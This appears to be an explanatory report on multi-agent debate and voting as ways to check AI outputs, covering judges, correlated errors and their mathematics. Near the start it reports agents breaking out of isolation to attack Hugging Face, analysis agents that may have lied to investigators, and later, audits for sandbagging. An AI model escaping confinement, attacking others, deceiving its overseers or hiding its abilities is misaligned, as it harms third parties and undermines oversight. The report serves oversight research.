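# Multi-agent debate as a way to check AI outputs

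## What multi-agent debate is and what an overseer wants from it

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several AI models answer the same question and read or criticize one another's answers. A vote, a scoring rule or a judge then decides the result. The models are nearly always large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and they debate in ordinary prose. Some researchers use debate to get better answers. Others use it to help an overseer, the person or weaker model that has to decide whether to trust an answer.

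An overseer's first difficulty is often the amount of material to check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave most of the reading to other agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also found hard to spot-check.

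METR gives three reasons for caution about the result. The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and another made up differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Finally, METR could not rule out that they lied, since GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

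A reviewer can read every line of a proof or a software patch and still lack the knowledge to see the flaw. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor check a more capable AI system. An overseer who hands the check to a second AI still has to check the second AI. Debate is meant to get around this problem by setting models against each other, so that their disagreements show the overseer where to look.

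### Two origins

The oversight version came first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent gains only what the other loses, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

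Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that each side thought strongest, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy to complexity theory, but treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question. They could hardly test it in prose, because language models in 2018 were nowhere near able to hold such a debate.

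Five years later they could, but Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used "debate" to mean something else in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several copies of one ChatGPT model, usually three, each solve a problem alone. A program then pasted the other copies' solutions into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer. The procedure has no judge and no winner, and the copies have no reason to oppose each other. The aim is a single common answer that is better than any copy would have given alone.

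The two are easy to mix up because both involve several models, several rounds and the name "debate". Du and colleagues list the 2018 proposal as the work most similar to theirs, but note that it has humans assess the exchange. Oversight researchers sometimes stress the difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) puts the word "debate" in quotation marks when referring to the kind that ends in a vote.

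The difference matters because Irving and colleagues count a debate as successful if the judge reaches a better verdict, while Du and colleagues count it as successful if the final answer is better. If a debate leads the judge to reject a model's wrong answer, the overseer has what they wanted, even though nobody has produced the right answer. If three copies of a model converge on an answer that happens to be right, the benchmark score goes up, but an overseer who doesn't already know the answer sees only that the models agree, and they can also agree on an error. Du and colleagues found that their debates usually ended in consensus, sometimes on a wrong answer, which the models would then confidently affirm.

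### Roles, rounds and four formats

A debater is a model that gives or defends an answer. A judge is the person or model that reads the debate and decides, and is usually weaker than the debaters. When one debater gives an answer and another checks it for errors, the first is the proposer and the second is the critic. In a round, every debater speaks once. This report follows *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) in calling the independent first answers round 0. Du and colleagues call the same answers Round 1, so round counts can differ by one between papers.

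The formats are easiest to compare on a small problem. A depot ships 24 crates a day for 15 days, each crate holds 36 bottles, and 5% of the bottles break. How many arrive whole? One model multiplies 24 by 36 and gets 844. It multiplies that by 15 to get 12,660, subtracts 633 broken bottles and answers 12,027. The later steps follow correctly from the first, but 24 × 36 is 864, so the right answer is 12,312. Someone skimming the solution would see a sound method and plausible numbers.

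In **parallel mode**, the models answer at the same time without seeing one another's answers, and a program compares the answers or takes a vote. If one model answers 12,027 and two others reach the correct answer, 12,312, the vote corrects the error. Even without a vote, the overseer can see from the disagreement that at least one model is wrong. If one of the other two makes the same mistake, the wrong answer wins two to one.

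In **iterative mode**, the models read one another's solutions and revise their own. The model that answered 12,027 may recheck its first line and find the mistake. It may also conform, meaning that it switches because the other two hold a different answer and not because of their reasons. Here conformity happens to give the right answer, but if two models were wrong and one right, it would spread the error. The order of speaking also varies. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) contrasts synchronous debate, in which all models answer at once and see only earlier rounds, with round-robin debate, in which models speak in turn and also see what others have already said in the current round. If the first speaker in a round-robin debate answers 12,027, every other model sees that wrong answer before giving its own.

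**Anti-conformity mode** is iterative mode with an instruction to resist changing answers. *Free-MAD* (2025) prompts each model to identify exactly what is wrong in the others' reasoning, not to adopt an answer because the majority holds it, and to keep its own conclusion if it can't determine who is right. The model with 12,027 should change its answer only once it has found that 844 should be 864, and a model with 12,312 should keep its answer however many others disagree. The risk is that a model that can't find its own mistake will also keep its answer.

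In **adversarial debate**, the debaters argue before a judge who decides. In the 2018 design, two debaters defend their own answers against each other. In the version that Elasky and colleagues test, a critic examines a proposer's answer and may agree with it. A good critic of the bottle solution points out that 24 × 36 is 864, so the judge only has to check one multiplication instead of the whole solution. If a bad critic instead attacks the 5% step, which is correct, a judge who takes the objection on trust will reject the wrong answer for a bad reason, and will reject a correct solution just as readily.

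Papers use "parallel" in two senses. *CortexDebate* (2025) calls a debate parallel when all models speak at the same time after reading the previous round's answers. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses the word for the first answers, which the models give before reading one another's. From here on, "parallel mode" refers only to setups in which the models never see one another's answers, so *CortexDebate*'s parallel debate counts as iterative mode with simultaneous rounds.

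### What debate has to beat

Debate uses several times as much compute as asking one model once, so a good result means little without a baseline for comparison. Five baselines recur in the literature.

| Baseline | On the bottle problem | What a win over it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | One model solves the problem once | The whole procedure adds something |
| Self-correction | The same model rereads and revises its solution, with no other answer in view | The gain needs other models' answers, and a second look would not have been enough |
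| Majority vote | Several models answer separately and the most frequent answer wins | The gain comes from the exchange and not just from extra attempts |
| Consultancy | One model argues for 12,027 before the judge, with no opponent | The opponent helps |
| Judge alone | The judge sees the problem and the solution, with no arguments | Listening to arguments helps at all |

The first three baselines suit debates meant to produce a better final answer. Du and colleagues tested all three on arithmetic, school mathematics and chess, and debate outperformed each one. Majority vote is the hardest to beat in a fair comparison, because it also draws on several models. For a debate before a judge, the relevant baselines are consultancy and the judge alone.

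Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments with both human and AI judges found it less accurate than debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this setup can make consultancy look artificially weak, since it may force a model to argue for an answer it would never have given. In their "open" consultancy, the model defends the answer it actually gave, which is closer to what an overseer faces in practice and a harder baseline for debate to beat.

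Two papers use similar names for the judge-alone baseline and a different test. *Humans Correct Their Judgments through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses "direct question-answering" for the baseline, in which judges see the question and the candidate answers without any debate. Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" for asking a model to solve the task from scratch, which measures how hard the task is, not how well a judge can check someone else's answer.

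### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all of them is 90% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones. An overseer therefore needs two numbers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers, such as 12,027, that the judge approves. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers, such as 12,312, that it rejects. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. This score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, however many there are of each.

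Even on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A judge that catches every error but rejects 58% of the correct work scores 71%, and so does one that approves all the correct work but also 58% of the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Overall, the models rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and that figure rose to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of the checks behind them. The models could always see the review that exposed each error, so the near-perfect detection doesn't carry over to errors that are harder to find.

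Chen and colleagues separate the two abilities with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of wrong answers that an overseer rejects, F the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the overseer tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind, with lower values meaning more readily. A critic that always finds something to complain about could lead the overseer to accept fewer wrong answers just by lowering c, without making it any better at spotting errors.

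Judges can err in the other direction too. Among the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models, roughly 60–65% of mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer. (That is a share of mistakes and not a false acceptance rate, so it also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw.)

The false alarm rate an overseer can tolerate depends on how rare real problems are. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging cases, where an agent hides what it can do. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, an auditor this accurate would correctly flag about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 495 others. Hall and Thompson think such auditors are very useful for estimating how common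 misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

### How researchers build debates

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive survey of the field, covering 141 studies that contain 151 distinct designs. It defines debate as two or more AI agents discussing the same task, with the ability to put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and a single model reflecting on its own work. By that standard, parallel mode and a single critique that goes straight to a judge aren't debate either, though both matter to an overseer as alternatives that need less compute.

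Motger and colleagues sort the designs along three dimensions, which are participants, interaction and agreement. The participants dimension covers which models take part and in what roles; 81.5% of designs include debates in which every agent runs on the same model. Interaction covers who sees what and when. Agents speak simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and in turn in 42.4%, and most of the rest mix the two. Agreement covers how the debate ends. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%.

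Most designs make the same choices. In 72.2% of them every agent receives every other agent's messages, in 86.1% the messages are passed on word for word, and in 94.7% the agents keep no memory beyond the current debate. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers settled on this pattern by convention rather than systematic comparison, and the few studies that did compare alternatives often found that they performed as well or used fewer resources. The survey's database search required the phrase "multi-agent debate" or its abbreviation, so oversight research that just says "debate" could enter only through citations, and the last search dates from July 2025. Its warning about comparing published results holds despite these limits. A debate setup involves around a dozen interacting decisions, and when papers leave some of them unstated, a gap between two results may come from the speaking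 order or the choice of model as easily as from the debate itself.

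## Choosing the models and comparing their independent answers (parallel mode)

Parallel mode is simple to implement. A program sends the same question to each model in a separate context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the other models. It then converts the answers to a common format so it can compare them, and either takes a vote or gives the overseer a list of disagreements to settle.

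A simple program can fail to match answers that a person would treat as the same, such as "12,312" and "roughly 12,300 bottles". *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, where only a letter has to match, and still needed several rules. Its program looks for an explicit final answer, then for looser phrasings, and failing that, takes the last valid letter in the text. It drops answers it can't read and breaks ties alphabetically. In the debates whose records they released, the alphabetical rule settled about one vote in ten. That is harmless for scoring a benchmark, but an overseer would want to know that the models had tied.

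### The arithmetic of voting

Take a yes/no question and five models that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If each model is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is correct 68% of the time with five models and 73% with nine. Its accuracy approaches 100% as more models are added. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. On questions the models usually get wrong, a vote does worse than a single model. If each model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 32% of the time with five models and 27% with nine.

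The benefit of a majority vote depends on the models making independent errors. If the five models are each right 60% of the time and fail on exactly the same questions, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

Voting can tolerate more errors on open-ended questions, because the wrong answers can differ from one another. Suppose five models are each right 40% of the time on problems like the bottle shipment, and their wrong answers never match. The right answer then gets the most votes whenever at least two models find it, which happens 66% of the time. This advantage disappears if all the models that get the problem wrong answer 12,027.

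### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their overall agreement shows little about their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. With four options, two models guessing among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard matched 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. (Chance is a low bar here, since some wrong options would tempt anyone.)

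Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is a problem for an overseer, who would naturally pick the best models. Shared errors also distorted grading when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's. Those errors counted as correct, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the marker.

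Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of votes. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, the panel is worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation no panel of any size could be worth more than 2.6.

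The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

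A vote among models can miss many questions that at least one of them answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That last figure is the ceiling for any method that picks one of the models' answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes it as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate β. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions, and no pair's errors are correlated. Two different patterns fit this description. In the first, exactly two models fail on 75% of the questions and none fails on the rest, so β is 0 but the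 majority is wrong 75% of the time. In the second, all three fail on 25% of the questions and exactly one fails on the rest, so β is 25% and the majority is right 75% of the time.

Chen found that real models all fail on the same question more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in the pool missed the same 5.2% of questions, compared with a predicted 2.1–2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

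Perhaps some questions are just hard for everybody. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found substantial agreement between models on 27,842 items, but after adjusting for item difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was about zero. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, measured by disagreement among human annotators, but it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Zinner's kind of adjustment infers difficulty from test results, so it counts a question as difficult if a shared misconception leads most models to get it wrong. The vote fails on that question whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Switching to another company's model won't help if the question is hard for all of them.

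### What two agreeing checkers can miss

An overseer who only wants to know where to look can skip the vote and have two models check the same claim, investigating when they disagree. The danger is then a false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

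FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims would both accept only 0.5% of them if their errors were independent. If the weaker checker shared all of the better checker's errors, both would accept 5%, ten times as many, even though each checker's accuracy was unchanged. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5%, so disagreement would expose only half of the better checker's errors.

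Calculating this requires a set of claims already known to be false, which an overseer often lacks. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They ask both models about each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept the pair, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement without an answer key.

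The minimum this count gives can be far below the true number of errors. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent, so the count misses the errors. In tests on 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the count could show only that at least 11% were. The method will also work worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which most people would choose as checkers.

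### Eight AI reviewers on 1,404 papers

Most of these tests use short questions with fixed answers. Reviewing a research paper is closer to an overseer's job, because the reviewer must find the problems as well as judge them. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They covered the whole review process (independent reviews, author rebuttal, reviewer discussion and final decision) and compared each stage with what the human reviewers had done.

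Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But the full panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and its members' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Together, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Discussion didn't fix this. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with human ratings. Nine AI systems then acted as the final decision-maker. All nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. All nine recommended accepting one paper that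 the conference had rejected after reading the AI reviews, but most of them rejected it when they read the human reviews instead.

The gap between 11.2% and 5.8% probably overstates the harm, because the conferences had those same human reviews when they made their decisions. The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, and its main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for valid problems that only they noticed. But these limitations don't explain why the models' errors resemble one another so much more than the humans' do. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

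King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, so weak reviewers aren't an obvious explanation either. Even an excellent reviewer can add little to another that notices the same things. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper based on reviews for another machine learning conference, describes a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviewers agree too much, both about a given paper and from one paper to the next. It also says that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers, so authors can exploit the reviewers' shared preferences.

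An overseer can estimate how much a panel has missed by having people check what it did find. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) imagines a venue where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Unless the reviewers err independently, the overseer can't tell from the nominations alone whether all or none of the nominated papers deserve acceptance. With the experts' verdicts, the overseer can estimate how many deserving papers the reviewers missed.

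Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. So the first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 36, or one in six. If the first reviewer also caught one in six of the papers the second missed, those 30 came from a pool of 180, which leaves 150 acceptable papers that nobody nominated. The true number is higher if the two tend to notice the same papers, as the studies of shared errors suggest. The same calculation would work for bugs in a program or flaws in an argument.

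### Mixing model families

If models trained alike fail alike, the natural response is to combine models from different developers. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a theoretical argument for doing so. Let K be the best score that the stronger of two models can reach alone, and η the useful knowledge that only the other model has. If the two could pool everything they know, the gain would be

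Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

Two models with the same knowledge have η = 0 and gain nothing. With K at 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds less than 0.01 to the score, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2, so combining models that differ only slightly is hardly worthwhile. Each additional model with the same amount of new knowledge adds less than the one before.

The formula assumes a linear score and perfect pooling, so under it an extra model can never do harm. Real procedures don't guarantee this, but experiments support the general idea. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they seldom beat a single model reasoning step by step, let alone a vote over its repeated answers. They then had each agent pick a model at random from a varied set for each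 response, changing nothing else, and every method they tried this with improved. However, the models in this experiment read one another's answers, and part of the gain could come from a stronger model joining the set.

Models from different developers make only slightly more independent errors than models from the same developer. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of general benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models an overseer picks matters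 far more than whether they share a developer.

Mixing models can also reduce accuracy when some are much weaker than others. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two others that are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right 79% of the time, so the overseer would do better to ask the strong model alone. The two weaker models would each have to be right at least 75% of the time for the vote to match the strong model. This is consistent with Chen's results, in which a varied group of models of similar quality beat repeated samples from one model, but combining models across the whole pool rarely beat the best one.

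The same trade-off applies when the overseer only looks for disagreements. We can illustrate this by applying Gorbett and colleagues' formula, with their two correlations, to a checker that accepts 5% of false claims.

| Second checker | Accepts this share of false claims | Error correlation | Share of the first checker's errors that disagreement exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 43% |
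| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 56% |
| Different family, much weaker | 30% | 0.26 | 18% |

So a checker from a different model family is worth choosing if it is equally accurate, but not if it is much weaker. The overseer can find out which case applies by testing the candidates on a few hundred questions of the relevant kind with known answers, which is more reliable than going by who developed them.

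### What a vote discards

A vote counts a guess and a near-certainty equally. Suppose two models each give answer A a 55% chance, and a third, which has strong evidence for B, gives A only 5%. A wins the vote two to one. But if the models' evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the correct way to combine the probabilities is to multiply them. A gets 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015 and B gets 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.192, which makes B about 93% likely.

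Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, describe this loss in general terms using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps adding noise, without further information about the truth. Blackwell proved that no ideal decision-maker does better with the garbled version. A vote count is a garbling of everything the models know, since anyone with all that knowledge could work out the count. The count alone isn't enough to recover that knowledge. The same is true of the outcome of a debate.

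Their own method is meant to keep more of the information. They ask each model the same question several times, use the responses to estimate the probability the model assigns to each option, and multiply the estimates across models. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the method outperformed the voting and debate methods they compared it with.

But multiplying the models' estimates is exact only if their knowledge is independent, and the evidence on shared errors shows that it usually isn't. Three copies of one model that each give A an 80% chance provide no more evidence than one copy does, yet multiplying their estimates yields 98%. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this overconfidence and report that performance changes smoothly as the models become more dependent. That may be good enough for choosing an answer, but an overseer shouldn't rely on the 98% to judge how far to trust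 it.

The theorem is also less applicable to plain mistakes, because it assumes that agents draw every correct conclusion from what they know. A model that calculates 24 × 36 as 844 already has the information it needs, and could correct the error by checking its work. For mistakes like this, the most useful thing a vote discards is the models' working. The overseer can't tell from a two-to-one vote for 12,312 where the third model went wrong, but can find the error by comparing the solutions, because the third model's first line has 844 where the others have 864.

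## Revising answers over several rounds (iterative mode)

When debaters read one another's working and answer again, a mistake like 844 for 24 × 36 can be corrected or spread. Which happens more often depends on who is debating and what each debater has read before answering.

### What each debater sees

Du and colleagues used simultaneous rounds. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), describe the procedure formally:

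1. In round 0, every debater gets the question alone and writes a response.
2. In each later round, a program combines the question with all the responses from the previous round, sends the same text to every debater and collects their new responses.
3. The debate ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if all the debaters agree. If they still disagree at the end, the program usually takes a majority vote.

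When debaters speak in turn, the steps are different:

1. The first debater gets the question alone.
2. The second gets the question and the first debater's response, the third gets both earlier responses, and so on.
3. Later rounds keep the same order, and each debater reads everything that anyone has said so far.

With three debaters, A, B and C, the two procedures differ as follows.

| | Simultaneous rounds | Speaking in turn |
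| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | All three see only the question | A sees only the question; B also sees A's answer; C also sees A's and B's |
| First revision | All three see the three first answers | A sees the three first answers; B also sees A's revision; C also sees A's and B's revisions |

When debaters speak in turn, there is no real round 0. If three debaters speak four times each, only the first of the twelve statements is independent. An overseer who wants independent answers to compare has to ask for them separately before the debate starts.

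### The first gains, and a comparison with voting

In 2023 tests by Du and colleagues, copies of ChatGPT got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right after debating, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 72.1% for self-correction. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0%, voting 81.0% and self-correction 75.0%.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much of the benefit of debate comes from the exchange and how much from having several answers to count. They ran five copies of a small open-weight model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. They compared a vote over the round 0 answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. In some debates each copy read all the other copies' responses, in others it read only some of them, and in others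 a central agent combined the responses.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy answering once | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote over round 0 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some of the others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent, best result | 66.7% | 60.9% |

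The vote beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates generally did worse. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. It scored 99% on arithmetic, against 76% for the best debate set-up, and 94.0% on school mathematics, against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks, debate was level or slightly ahead, averaging 70.3% against the vote's 69.1%. Choi and colleagues report two different scores for the same debate on formal logic, however, and the lower one would put debate behind the vote on that benchmark. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate set-up on six of the seven benchmarks.

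The difference was smaller with stronger models. With three copies of GPT-4, a vote and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on all four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

They also found a possible explanation for some of the earlier gains. Their own prompts told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format that a program could read reliably. When they instead extracted Qwen's answers to the school mathematics problems with Du and colleagues' method, the vote dropped from 94.0% to 67.0% and debate from 88.7% to 75.3%. Debate now seemed to beat the vote by eight points because the program marked correct answers as wrong. This shows that the method of extracting answers can reverse the result, but it doesn't prove that the 2023 gains came from the same problem, since Du and colleagues used a different model.

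### A debater that only counts answers

To explain why debate added so little, Choi and colleagues model a debater that counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. Its belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. If the counts are (4, 3, 3) and the first answer is correct, it gives the correct answer with probability 4/10 and each wrong one with probability 3/10. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every debater that gave that answer, including itself.

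If five identical debaters all start with counts of (4, 3, 3) and read one another's answers, then on average 5 × 4/10 = 2 of the five answers are right. The expected count for the right answer rises from 4 to 6 and the total rises from 10 to 15, so the expected belief in the right answer is 6/15, still 40%.

The starting numbers make no difference. If the right answer has a count of a out of a total of A, and the debater reads n answers, its expected new belief is

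(a + n × a/A) / (A + n) = a/A

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. In a single debate the belief can still move a long way, rising to 9/15 (60%) if all five answers are right and falling to 4/15 (27%) if none is. These movements cancel out on average, so under this model further rounds don't make the average debater more accurate.

Rounds of revision make the debaters' errors more alike. In round 0, the five draw their answers independently, and a vote is right about 45% of the time (with ties settled at random). After one exchange, all five have read the same answers and share the same new belief, whether it went up or down. The vote's accuracy then drops to about 44%, and it keeps falling as the debaters converge. If they all agree, the vote returns their common answer, which is right 40% of the time.

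Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by running the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point. On formal logic, the debaters' average accuracy changed by −0.5 to +2.3 percentage points from one round to the next, which is close to no change.

A martingale seems to fit less well at the start of a debate. A Qwen copy answering alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic problems right. In the first debate round for which Choi and colleagues report an average, the copies got only 54.0% right, and the figure then stayed near 50%. The first exchange seems to have made the answers on these problems much worse, which a martingale doesn't predict.

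The assumption most likely to fail is that a debater counts answers without weighing the reasons for them. Such a debater would give one vote each to a solution with 24 × 36 = 864 and one with 24 × 36 = 844. A real model that sees both lines can do the multiplication and reject the wrong one, and corrections like this would raise the average. A model that is persuaded by a confident but bad argument would lower it. The theorem describes the case where neither effect outweighs the other.

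It also requires that each debater's belief match the average belief of the debaters it reads. That holds for identical copies that all read one another, but not for a mixed team. If one debater has a count of 8 out of 10 for the right answer and two others have 4 out of 10, an exchange lowers the first debater's expected belief from 80% to 74% and raises that of the other two from 40% to 43%. The team's average stays at 53%, so mixing models doesn't help debaters that only count answers.

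Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could gain if correct answers survived, using the answer key to stop debaters from abandoning them. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the plain vote. Without the key, they tried having debaters keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes brought two-round debate to about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

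### How a repeated mistake outweighs the question

A counting debater treats every answer as a fresh piece of evidence, which is a problem when several debaters share a mistake. Estornell and Liu analyse this with a different model. They assume that a debater first infers an idea behind the question, such as a method for solving it, and then writes its answer from that idea. Every response that it reads changes how likely each idea seems:

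P(idea | question, responses) ∝ P(idea | question) × P(response 1 | idea) × … × P(response n | idea)

For example, a debater working alone might consider the right method four times as likely as a wrong one. If each response it reads is twice as likely to come from the wrong method, two such responses make the methods equally likely. Five make the wrong method eight times as likely as the right one. The formula gives all five full weight even if they come from copies of one model that misunderstood the question in the same way, and so contain little more evidence than a single response.

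Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model. As the number of identical debaters grows, the chance approaches zero that another round will change which idea they find most likely. As more responses share an idea, that idea comes to determine the next answer, and the minority responses and the question lose their influence. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more debaters share a misconception.

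The first two results hold in the limit of many debaters or responses, so they don't give the risk for a team of three. The theoretical model also has no step in which a debater checks a particular line, since the question and the other responses can affect a debater's answer only through the idea it infers. With those caveats, the theory explains why adding copies of the same AI model is a poor way to fix a shared error.

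### Ten copies, with and without one another's answers

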